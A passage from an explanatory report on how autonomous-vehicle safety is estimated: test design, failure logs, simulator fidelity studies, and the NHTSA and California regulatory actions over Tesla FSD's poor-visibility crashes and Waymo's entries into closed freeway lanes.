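This is the original rate multiplied by the chance that every test missed the fault. For scenario-based testing, the formula is the same except that each test of type i has its own chance dᵢ of revealing the fault. If the fault is spread evenly over all the types, scenario-based testing is better only when its tests are more likely than random ones to reveal it (d > q).

Suppose a fault affects one scenario in 10,000, and all the affected scenarios are of a single type. The developers can run 10,000 tests. They either draw the scenarios at random or run 100 tests on each of 100 types.

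| Type that contains the fault | Share of driving | Failure rate within the type | Chance that scenario-based tests miss it | Chance that random tests miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child runs out from behind a bus | 0.1% | 10% | 0.003% | 37% |
| Car ahead brakes in city traffic | 20% | 0.05% | 95% | 37% |

Random driving includes only about 10 encounters with a child behind a bus (first row) and about 2,000 cases of a car braking ahead (second row), while the scenario-based tests include 100 of each. The two methods do equally well for a type of situation that makes up 1% of driving, because both then test it 100 times.

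If developers knew which type contained the fault, they could run all their tests there, but they would then have little need to search. They also can't judge progress by the number of faults they find. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which many faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing dozens of those would improve safety less than repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

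Driving random miles in Palo Alto is a good way to find the faults that matter there, but a car that will be used in Seattle also needs tests on rainy nights.

### Logs that do not record the type of failure

Failure logs don't always record enough detail to support a claim. Salako and Muhammad examine a safety monitor that checks each manoeuvre the car plans and either allows it or intervenes, for instance by braking. The monitor can miss a hazard or raise a false alarm, and a log may show only that one of these errors occurred, not which.

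Salako and Muhammad prove that conservative inference doesn't close this gap, even though it assumes the least favourable prior. They assume an assessor who is 90% confident that the monitor meets their target of about one error in 9 billion classifications, and that neither type of error is rarer than one in a million billion. As long as there are no errors, it makes no difference whether the log records which type an error is.

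The monitor then makes one error, after about 900 billion correct classifications. The assessor wants to know how many more correct classifications would restore 95% confidence. If the log records which type of error occurred, the answer is about 10 trillion, which would take about 32,000 years of operation at ten classifications a second. If it doesn't, the same conservative method gives about 10 billion, which would take about 32 years.

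A simplified case shows where the factor comes from. A good monitor makes one error in 10,000 classifications, and a bad one makes one in 1,000. If the assessor knows only that an error occurred, the bad monitor is ten times as likely to have made it. But suppose the error was a missed hazard. The good monitor might miss only one hazard in 10 million classifications, with the rest of its errors being false alarms, while the bad monitor's errors might all be missed hazards. The bad monitor would then be 10,000 times as likely to have made this error. An assessor who doesn't know the type of error never considers that possibility, and so regains confidence too easily.

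A single missed hazard can even reduce confidence in the monitor to zero. This can happen if the assessor can set a minimum only for the total error rate, not for each type of error. A good monitor might then never miss a hazard, so one miss rules out that possibility, and no number of correct classifications can restore confidence.

These are worst cases from theorems, and the error counts are illustrative. Evidence that both types of error occur at some realistic minimum rate would narrow the gap. But the results show that an assessor can be too optimistic even when using a method proven to be conservative, because the proof covers only the information that went into the calculation.

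When a log doesn't record the type of each error, Salako and Muhammad suggest that the assessor calculate the confidence for every possible division of the errors by type and use the lowest. Two errors, for example, could be two missed hazards, two false alarms, or one of each.

Keeping better logs is the other solution, but an extra column isn't enough. A safe outcome after the monitor brakes doesn't show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had carried on, using a model of how other road users would have reacted. The log therefore has to keep the sensor data from before the intervention.

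### Reweighting one test period to match another

Road conditions change between tests even when nobody plans it. A company may test one version of its software in a week with roadworks and the next version in a week without, then credit the new software with the smoother rides. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) presents a way to detect and correct for such changes, using logs from real road tests. It was developed by Lu, Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi.

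A network takes the road layout and the movements of the car and surrounding road users in each segment of a log, typically 10 to 15 seconds long, and compresses them into 64 numbers. A second network then predicts from these numbers which of two sets of logs the segment came from. An accuracy of 50% means it has found no difference between the sets. Its accuracy was 53.4% for different weeks in the same region and 66.5% for different regions.

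If the difference is small but detectable, the method looks for groups of similar segments that are more common in one period than in the other. In the road tests, these included U-turns, large vehicles cutting in, and roadworks that made the car slow down. Each segment from the first period then gets a weight:

weight = share of the group in the second period / share of the group in the first period

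If large vehicles cutting in made up 2% of the first period and 4% of the second, each such segment from the first period counts twice. Segments outside these groups keep a weight of 1. The weighted average estimates how the same software would perform in the second period.

Lu and colleagues tested this with one software version over three weeks. They measured how often the ride became uncomfortable, using a formula that DiDi keeps private. Their estimates for the second and third weeks were off by 0.96% and 0.50% of the true rate. A separate test covered three full days of driving, with about 90,000 scenarios a day. Using the first day's rate unchanged for the other two days gave errors of 4.21% and 6.49%, and reweighting cut them to 0.63% and 0.97%.

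These errors are small, but there was little to correct. In one comparison between weeks, the rate changed only from 6.24% to 6.08%. On the full days, about 1.1% of scenarios, or roughly 1,000 a day, were uncomfortable, and a count of that size has a standard error of about 3% from chance alone. Two such comparisons can't establish that the method is reliably accurate to within 1%. In an artificial example with a larger change and a known answer, reweighting removed 71% of the error.

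The result also depends on how many numbers the first network compresses each segment into. With 128 instead of 64, the method found no groups that differed between the periods, so it had nothing to correct.

Reweighting can't correct for situations that are missing from the first period. If no segments in the first period had snow but 5% in the second did, the formula would divide by zero. Lu and colleagues leave out groups with too few segments from either period, so their estimate would exclude the second period's snowy segments. They also assume that similar segments have the same chance of an uncomfortable ride in both periods. Weather is not among the inputs they list, so two segments with the same movements could count as similar even if one road was dry and the other icy.

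The method also no longer applies once the periods can be told apart with about 60% accuracy. The comparison between regions exceeded that limit, so Lu and colleagues have a correction for two weeks in one city, but not for a move as large as from Palo Alto to Seattle.

Even where the correction works, it requires driving logs from the second period, and the developers could count the uncomfortable rides in those logs directly, as Lu and colleagues did to check their estimates. The method is more useful for comparing an old software version with a new one under the same conditions. It would help little in predicting deaths, because a test period without any deaths has none to reweight.

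## Simulation: when simulated failures stand for real ones

Driving logs show how a car handles snow only if someone has driven it in snow. Developers also can't wait for a child to run out from behind a bus to find out how the car reacts. A simulator can produce both situations as often as developers like, without endangering anyone. It draws what the car's camera would see, the driving software responds, and the simulator moves the car and draws the next image. Developers can repeat the same tests after every software update.

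A simulator only approximates the road, the traffic, the sensors and the car. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of these differences and describes two ways they can mislead. If the simulator is easier than reality, it gives false confidence, because the car passes tests that it would fail on the road. This is the greater danger for a safety claim. If the simulator has flaws that make the software fail, it gives false alarms, and engineers waste time on failures that would never happen on the road.

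### Why a realistic image is not enough

A network can be sensitive to details that people don't notice and indifferent to ones that look wrong to people. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested how well artificial weather predicts performance in real weather. They took networks trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on, and scored each one on Cityscapes photographs with artificial effects added and on photographs taken in bad conditions.

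| Artificial effect | Real condition | Correlation between the networks' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The artificial snow looked different from real snow to people, but the networks that performed badly on one tended to perform badly on the other. Artificial fog was a poor guide to performance in real fog. Laying a picture of frost over the photograph worked better.

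The researchers averaged each network's scores over all 15 artificial effects and found a correlation of 0.76 with scores in real conditions. They conclude that artificial effects are reliable for comparing networks. Predicting a failure rate requires more, because a correlation doesn't measure how far apart the artificial and real scores are. If every network scored 30 points lower in real snow than in artificial snow, the correlation could still be perfect.

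*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) compares four AI models that look for road debris in drone images. The models ranked in the same order on real and synthetic images, but all four scored lower and raised more false alarms on the synthetic ones. The synthetic test would have helped a developer choose the best model, but not estimate how often it would fail.

Engineers interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator can be good enough for testing how a car plans its route but unsuitable for testing perception. A planner needs plausible positions and speeds, while a pedestrian detector also depends on reflections, materials and the behaviour of the sensor.

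### Comparing failure rates on the road and in simulation

Zhao and colleagues, who defined the probability of failure per scenario, also propose a test of whether a simulator gives the right value for it. They call the property risk estimation fidelity. Developers estimate the failure rate of the same car from road scenarios and from simulated ones. They choose a tolerance ε and a small allowed chance of disagreement α, and the simulator passes if

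P(|simulated estimate − road estimate| < ε) > 1 − α

The gap between the two estimates has three parts:

gap = (simulated estimate − true simulated rate) + (true simulated rate − true road rate) + (true road rate − road estimate)

The first and last parts are sampling errors, which shrink as the developers run more scenarios of each kind. The middle part is the simulator's bias. More runs don't change it, so the developers have to improve the simulator to reduce it.

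Zhao and colleagues illustrate the test with made-up numbers: a tolerance of 0.02 (2 percentage points) and a required probability of 0.95. "Failure" here means a near-miss.

1. On the road, the car has 17 near-misses in 500 scenarios, a rate of 3.4% with a standard error of 0.81 points.
2. In simulation, it has 45 near-misses in 2,000 comparable scenarios, a rate of 2.25% with a standard error of 0.33 points.
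3. The gap is −1.15 points. Its standard error is the square root of 0.81² + 0.33², or 0.88 points.
4. A bell curve with that centre and spread has 83% of its area between −2 and +2 points. The required figure is 95%, so the simulator fails.

The developers first try more simulation. With 102 near-misses in 4,000 scenarios, the probability rises to 0.91, which is still too low. Most of that rise comes from a higher near-miss rate in the new runs. If the rate had stayed at 2.25%, 4,000 scenarios would have given 0.84, and even an unlimited number only 0.85, because the road tests' sampling error would remain.

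The developers then improve the simulator and run 2,000 new scenarios, which produce 58 near-misses. The gap is now half a percentage point, the probability is just above 0.95, and the simulator passes. If it had failed again, Zhao and colleagues would recommend reporting the smallest tolerance at which it passes. They also recommend repeating the test after release, when more road data are available.

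The 500 road scenarios limit how strict the test can be. Even with unlimited simulated runs and identical observed rates, the simulator could not pass with a tolerance below about 1.6 percentage points.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The formulas assume that scenarios are independent, that the road scenarios come from the operational profile, and that the simulated ones have a comparable mix. They also assume enough failures for the bell curve to be a good approximation.

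The observed gap of 1.15 points was within the 2-point tolerance. The 0.83 is the chance that the gap would again be under 2 points if the developers repeated both sets of tests and the true rates equalled the observed ones. Zhao and colleagues caution that their confidence statement is not a probability distribution for the simulator's actual error.

The test also treats both directions of error alike, although a simulator that omits real hazards is far more dangerous than one that adds false ones. In the example, the improved simulator passes even though it still produces fewer near-misses than occur on the road. Zhao and colleagues' list of future work includes a version of the test that treats the two errors differently.

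Passing the test doesn't make simulated scenarios as good as real ones. In the example, the developers then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and get a 95% interval of 2.69% to 2.98% for the failure rate in the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone give an interval of 1.8% to 5.0% for the real rate. If the simulator can be wrong by the full 2 points, the real rate could still be as high as 5.0%, so the extra simulation has not lowered the upper limit.

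A matching total also doesn't mean that the same things go wrong, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the car has near-misses in 2% of day scenarios and 4.8% of night ones, and the simulator reverses these rates. In a city with equal amounts of day and night driving, the real and simulated totals are both 3.4%. In a city where 90% of the driving is at night, the real rate is 4.5% and the simulated one is 2.3%. Developers who want to reweight simulated results for Seattle therefore need the rates to match within each type of scenario, and checking this takes far more road data than comparing the totals.

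### When the road sample has no failures

Suppose "failure" means a crash, and the car crashes in one scenario in 10,000. A sample of 500 road scenarios then has a 95% chance of containing no crashes. In that case, the road estimate is zero, and so is the standard error the formula gives. If the simulator has a defect that makes crashes impossible, its estimate and standard error are also zero, and the calculation shows perfect agreement at any tolerance.

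A simulator that produces far too many crashes would also pass. Ten crashes in 2,000 simulated scenarios is 50 times the true rate, but the difference is only about half a percentage point. A smaller tolerance wouldn't help, because by the 3/n rule, 500 scenarios without a crash show only that the real rate is below 0.6%. They can't distinguish a simulator with one crash in 200 scenarios from one with one crash in a million.

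Zhao and colleagues conclude that failing the test is good evidence that the simulator is inaccurate or the road sample unrepresentative, but passing is much weaker evidence that both are sound. For rare failures, they would add evidence about the simulator's physical models and how carefully its makers developed it. They leave the Bayesian method for combining this evidence to future work. Developers can instead compare near-misses, which are common enough to count, but a simulator that reproduces these accurately could still be wrong about crashes.

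### Whether the network relies on the same evidence

Another way to check a simulator is to test whether the network gives its answers for the same reasons in simulation as in reality. A steering network might turn left in a real scene because of the lane markings, and in the simulated copy because of an odd patch of sky. The outputs would match, but the simulated result would be a poor guide to how the network steers when the markings are worn. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, tried to measure this difference in reasons.

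For each image, a program searches for a small change to the pixels that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The places where the pixels change most form a map of the decisive evidence. The researchers make one map for the real image and one for its synthetic counterpart, reduce both to a coarse grid, and average the squared differences between them. They call the result decisive-feature fidelity, although a lower value means a closer match. A second version averages each map over kinds of object, such as road, poles and sky, to show which kinds gain or lose influence in the synthetic image.

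The experiment used 96 real images from KITTI, a collection of recorded drives, each matched with a frame from a computer-made copy of the same drive. Ten image generators each produced a synthetic version of every scene. Three networks with frozen weights then processed the real and synthetic images. One predicted a steering angle, one marked the drivable area, and one marked the lane lines. This gave 2,880 comparisons.

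In 426 of them, or 14.8%, the synthetic image ranked well for appearance and matching output but badly for matching evidence. That is slightly more than the 13.5%, or about 389 cases, expected if the two rankings were unrelated. More importantly, how closely the outputs matched was almost no help in predicting how closely the evidence matched. If it had been a good guide, the correlation between the similarity of the outputs and the difference between the maps would have been strongly negative. It was +0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines.

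Correlations this weak could also mean that the maps are mostly noise, so Safaei and colleagues tested the method on a case with a known answer. They trained one copy of the steering network to read the steering angle from a small patch in a corner of the image, and another copy to ignore the patch and use the road. On 60 new images, the two copies matched the original network's outputs equally well. The first copy's map concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the level expected by chance, and it differed from the original network's map about twice as much as the second copy's map did. The method can therefore detect a network that gives the right output for the wrong reason, at least for steering. A similar check didn't work for the other two networks.

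The individual scores are less trustworthy. A different method of making the maps agreed well with the first on the drivable area (a correlation of 0.87) but hardly at all on steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). The synthetic images were also poor stand-ins for real ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average agreement between real and synthetic outputs was 0.45 for the drivable area and 0.12 for lane lines, so an image could rank well merely by being better than the others. Training the generators to preserve the decisive evidence brought no significant improvement.

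The study also didn't test whether a difference in evidence predicts failures on the road. Its main images cover three scenes, and a further check covers two others. Safaei and colleagues propose the method as a screen that gives reason to distrust a simulated result when the difference is large, but doesn't prove safety when it is small. The method takes about one second per map.

### A small car tested both ways

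Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran matched tests with a small physical car and a simulated copy of it. They tested two driving systems, a network that turned camera images directly into driving commands and a system that located obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them. A run counted as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

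| System | Course | Failures in reality | Failures in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network | Easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network | Hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Camera network | New room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Depth sensor and planner | Easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor and planner | Hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Depth sensor and planner | New room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The same simulator gave both false alarms and false confidence. Across the three courses, the camera network failed in 3 of 13 real runs and 5 of 13 simulated ones. The real and simulated failures never occurred on the same course, so comparing only the totals would hide the mismatch. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend in their 2026 review that researchers publish how often a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, and how often the reverse happens.

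Simulation overpredicted success on the hard course because the simulated depth sensor was better than the real one, so it did not reproduce the mistakes that the real sensor caused. When the researchers gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality.

Putting a real car in the loop but feeding it simulated images didn't help the camera network, which again failed all five runs on the hard course. Adding virtual objects to the real sensor data reproduced the real number of failures in every case the researchers tried. But this method requires a car in the real place, so tests in Palo Alto can include a virtual pedestrian but can't show what Seattle looks like.

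These samples are small and come from an indoor track. If only chance were at work, a split as uneven as four failures in eight runs against none in eight would occur in about one of every 13 experiments. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the camera network's results on the hard course.

### Using a simulator that is wrong by a constant amount

A biased simulator can still make road tests more informative if its errors are consistent. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, re-create real drives in a simulator and measure the same quantity in both. They then simulate many more recorded scenes and correct the road average:

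estimate = road average + β × (average over the extra simulations − average over the re-created drives)

β depends on how closely the real and simulated values vary together. If the simulator always puts other cars a metre too close, both averages in the brackets are a metre too low, so the bias cancels. The correction adjusts only for a road sample that happened to be easier or harder than usual.

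Together, 138 paired drives and 781 extra simulations gave an estimate of the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections that was as precise as one from 807 real drives alone. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995. In a test with a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the simulator's raw results barely improved the estimate.

This method is a better use of an imperfect simulator than requiring simulated and real failure rates to match, but it only estimates averages of quantities that developers can measure on every drive. If none of the paired real drives contains a crash, the real values don't vary, so β is zero and the simulator contributes nothing to the estimate. Luo and colleagues also assume that the real and simulated scenes come from the conditions of interest, so an estimate for Seattle requires drives in Seattle.

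### Conditions with no real data to check against

All these checks compare simulated results with real ones. If developers could collect enough data from foggy nights in Seattle to validate a simulator of those nights, they could test the pedestrian detector on the same data. They want the simulator mainly for conditions where they have little or no real data, and there they have to assume that a simulator validated in other conditions remains accurate.

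The measured gaps between simulation and reality give little support for that assumption. The small car's simulator matched reality perfectly on the easy course but gave the wrong result for the camera network on the hard course and in the new room. The simulator made right turns about 14% too tight and left turns 45% too tight, perhaps because its makers had adjusted it using right turns. In the tests of artificial weather, good results for snow would not have justified trusting the simulated fog.

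A second simulator can't replace real data. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn in their review that agreement between simulators doesn't imply agreement with reality. Two simulators may, for example, share the same simplified model of fog. Developers can get some idea of how well a simulator extrapolates by building it without their real data on another condition, such as rain, and then checking its predictions against those data. Accurate predictions for rain would justify giving the simulator's results for fog more weight, but the error in fog would remain unknown until someone tested the detector in real fog.

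## Tesla in poor visibility and Waymo on freeways: what happened in use

Tesla drivers have already driven in the fog, sun glare and dust that developers find hard to simulate. Many use Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises, and which monitors the road with cameras alone. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began a preliminary evaluation of FSD after four reported crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA closed the evaluation in March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). By then it had identified nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another.

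NHTSA opened engineering analysis EA26002 on the same day, in a second document with the same title. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2.4 million in the first stage. According to Electrek (2026), an engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall.

### What the warning system missed

Tesla began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021. It developed a degradation detection system for the camera-only design, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. The alleged defect is in this software. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never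 detected it.

NHTSA describes these as concerns and has not established that a better warning would have prevented any particular crash. The nine crashes can't be converted into a failure rate, because nobody has published how many miles FSD has driven in glare, fog or dust. The agency has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but calculating the rate would also require mileage by visibility. The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency is looking at six more incidents.

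Tesla holds that the driver remains responsible. Its manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, noted this in a 2025 message asking whether the company still stood by it. Tesla started work on an update to the warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA, and its analysis suggests the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 it announced a "direct photon-counting" technique that it said eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment when the engineering analysis opened, according to the Bloomberg report in Transport Topics.

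Some of Tesla's public statements are much bolder than its manuals. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about its trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether this and 14 other statements are accurate.

### What NHTSA has asked for

Those questions are part of NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 numbered requests. For two versions of the warning software, the agency asks for the number of correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and cases where it correctly raised no alarm, and for the threshold at which the software raises an alarm. It also asks how many training and test examples contained fog, glare or dust.

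Raising the threshold for a warning usually means fewer false alarms but more missed cases. Suppose poor visibility hides something important in 100 of every 100,000 minutes of driving. A system that catches 90% of those minutes, and gives a false alarm in 2% of the others, produces 90 useful alarms and about 2,000 false ones, so drivers will soon ignore it. If developers raise the threshold until only 0.1% of the other minutes set off an alarm, the false alarms fall to about 100, but the system might then catch only 60 of the 100 dangerous minutes. NHTSA has asked Tesla what it changed to reduce false alarms and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether the changes led to more missed cases. It has also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

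The number of correct alarms doesn't show how early each one came. A car at 65 miles per hour travels 29 metres a second. If a driver needs three seconds to look up, understand the problem and brake, an alert two seconds before the crash counts as a correct detection but comes too late to help. The letter therefore asks how long the system took to recognise fog or glare after it first appeared, and how long it then took to alert the driver.

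One of NHTSA's requests concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to changes in the warning system and to what Tesla knew about the limits of a camera-only design. The letter doesn't establish that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes, although the document's title suggests that radar improves safety.

Tesla had until 12 August to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the answers, including those on "Radar Saves Us", false alarms and the details of each crash. At that point the agency was still gathering evidence and had not concluded that the cars had a defect.

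### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver who could take over. In April 2026, they drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven of them drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo took its cars off freeways, updated the software and began returning them on 25 June. These details come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted for the 3,871 affected vehicles.

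The problem came back in the autumn. Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) reports at least eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, then a software update, and then three cars entering coned-off lanes a few days later. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an entry by three cars to 5 November. If these are the same three cars, it is unclear whether they entered before or after the update. An entry after the update would show that it didn't fully work, but an earlier one wouldn't be evidence either way.

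On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited the three cars, which had entered a construction zone on Highway 101, and another that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles as they held back traffic on Interstate 280. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must show its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they may return. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It paused freeway driving in its other markets but kept its cars running on surface streets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that its cars could previously use freeways in five of its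 13 operating areas.

Waymo then filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

A failure to detect cones or signs may not explain all of these events. Waymo reports that in the April events the cars failed to recognise the closure signs. For the May events, it gives the cause as wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. A car may therefore have detected every cone and still judged that driving between them was safer. A better detector wouldn't correct that judgement, and a forecast of the detector's recall wouldn't have predicted it.

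The June fix did not end the problem. It is harder to tell whether the fix made the cars enter closures less often, because Waymo would have to publish how many closures they passed before and after it.

### What 270 million miles show about a rare condition

Waymo's overall record is good. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported in November 2026 in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Injury crashes are common enough over that distance that chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Deaths are too rare for the same comparison, as Kalra and Paddock's calculation shows.

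The record is also weak evidence about how safely the cars handle closed freeway lanes. At the US rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a rough human benchmark, human drivers would have about 208 injuries in 270 million miles, and a fleet with 82% fewer would have about 37. If one mile in 10,000 passed a freeway closure, the fleet would drive 27,000 such miles. If the cars were 50 times as dangerous there as an average human driver is on an average road, that would add about one injury. The total would rise from 37 to 38, and the improvement over human drivers would fall from 82% to about 81.5%.

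Moreover, the November entries into construction zones caused no collisions, so they would appear in a crash count only as more miles without a crash. So California's regulator and Waymo can both be right, because the cars can be much safer than human drivers on average and still pose an unacceptable risk to people who repair freeways at night.

The share of closures that the cars enter would be more informative. If they encountered 3,000 independently chosen closures and entered none, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on that share, for closures like those in the sample.

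Tesla has made a much broader inference from mileage. In one of the posts that NHTSA asked about, the company noted that its global fleet drives half a million miles every three and a half minutes, and concluded that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, however rare. More miles bring more rare scenarios, but the developers can learn only from those they notice, and Tesla has told NHTSA that it could not identify its crashes uniformly.

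### Why unfamiliar inputs and errors are different things

A program can catch problems in operation by comparing each new image with the training data and raising an alarm if the image is too unusual, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. In their review, Hodge and colleagues find uses for it throughout development as well as on the road, for example as evidence in a safety case. The alarm measures how unfamiliar an image is, not whether the network has made an error. The share of unknown outcomes that O'Brien and colleagues calculated has the same limit, but it covers a whole collection of photographs, while a monitor in a car has to assess each image as it arrives.

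A network may detect a pedestrian in a carnival costume from the outline and movement, even if nothing in the training data looks similar. But low sun over an ordinary road may appear in thousands of training images, so a monitor that looks only for novelty would treat the scene as normal even if glare hid a stopped car. NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common in driving, so such a monitor could easily fail to flag them. The agency has not established whether this happened in Tesla's case.

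To illustrate how much the difference can matter, suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 images are unfamiliar, and that the network gets 10% of those wrong and 0.5% of the rest.

| | Images | Errors | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Familiar | 99,000 | 495 | 98,505 |

The error rate is 20 times as high for unfamiliar images, so an alarm does signal a higher risk of error. But even a monitor that flagged every unfamiliar image and no others would miss 495 of the 595 errors, and nine out of ten of its alarms would be for images the network got right.

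*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) describes a monitor that directly predicts whether a vehicle will stay safe. One network compresses recent camera images into short lists of numbers, and another forecasts how those numbers will change over the next moments. An evaluator then uses the forecast to estimate the probability that the vehicle will stay safe. The researchers calibrate this probability on further runs, so that about 95% of the moments given a 95% chance of safety turn out safe, and they derive a statistical bound on the remaining calibration error.

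On three benchmark tasks, forecasting first and then judging safety worked better over long periods than having a single network do both, and adapting the evaluator to changed images, without new labels, kept it accurate. An early prediction would be valuable to a driver who needs three seconds to react. But calibration describes an average. If 1,000 moments each get a 95% chance of safety and 950 turn out safe, the predictions are perfectly calibrated, even if the other 50 were the only moments in fog. The statistical bound also needs calibration runs that resemble the conditions of use, so the problem of moving from Palo Alto to Seattle remains.

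### Limits on where the car may drive, and what it does when something is wrong

Detecting a hazard protects people only if the car then responds safely. In May 2026, Waymo filed a recall because, on faster roads, its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might not be able to cross. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in how the cars responded after detecting the water. They needed a fallback, an action that would keep them safe.

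FSD's fallback is the driver, so it depends on the driver paying attention and getting enough warning. In a message to Tesla, Topka expressed concern about encouraging drivers to rely too much on the system. Waymo needs a fallback that works without a driver. After the spring incidents, it made its cars slow down when they detect a possible construction zone and gave its remote staff more ways to help. Neither change helps a car that hasn't detected the cones, unless someone notices where it is.

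As with the underwater robot's camera and sonar, it also matters whether the fault a safeguard has to correct affects the safeguard itself. When glare degrades a camera's image, software that uses the same camera to judge visibility has to detect the problem from that image.

The alternative is to keep the car out of conditions it can't handle, much as O'Brien's Safety Function kept the robot arm from attempting distant goals. NHTSA recorded that Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy for the flooding problem. Draft rules from the California DMV (2025) would require manufacturers to certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside their declared operational design domain.

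Such a limit works only if somebody can tell when the car is about to cross it. Road authorities announce planned closures, so Waymo can route its cars around those even if the cameras would miss the cones. But nobody can announce in advance that police will close a lane after a crash. A ban on all freeways covers both cases, but it also prevents every freeway trip that would have gone well.
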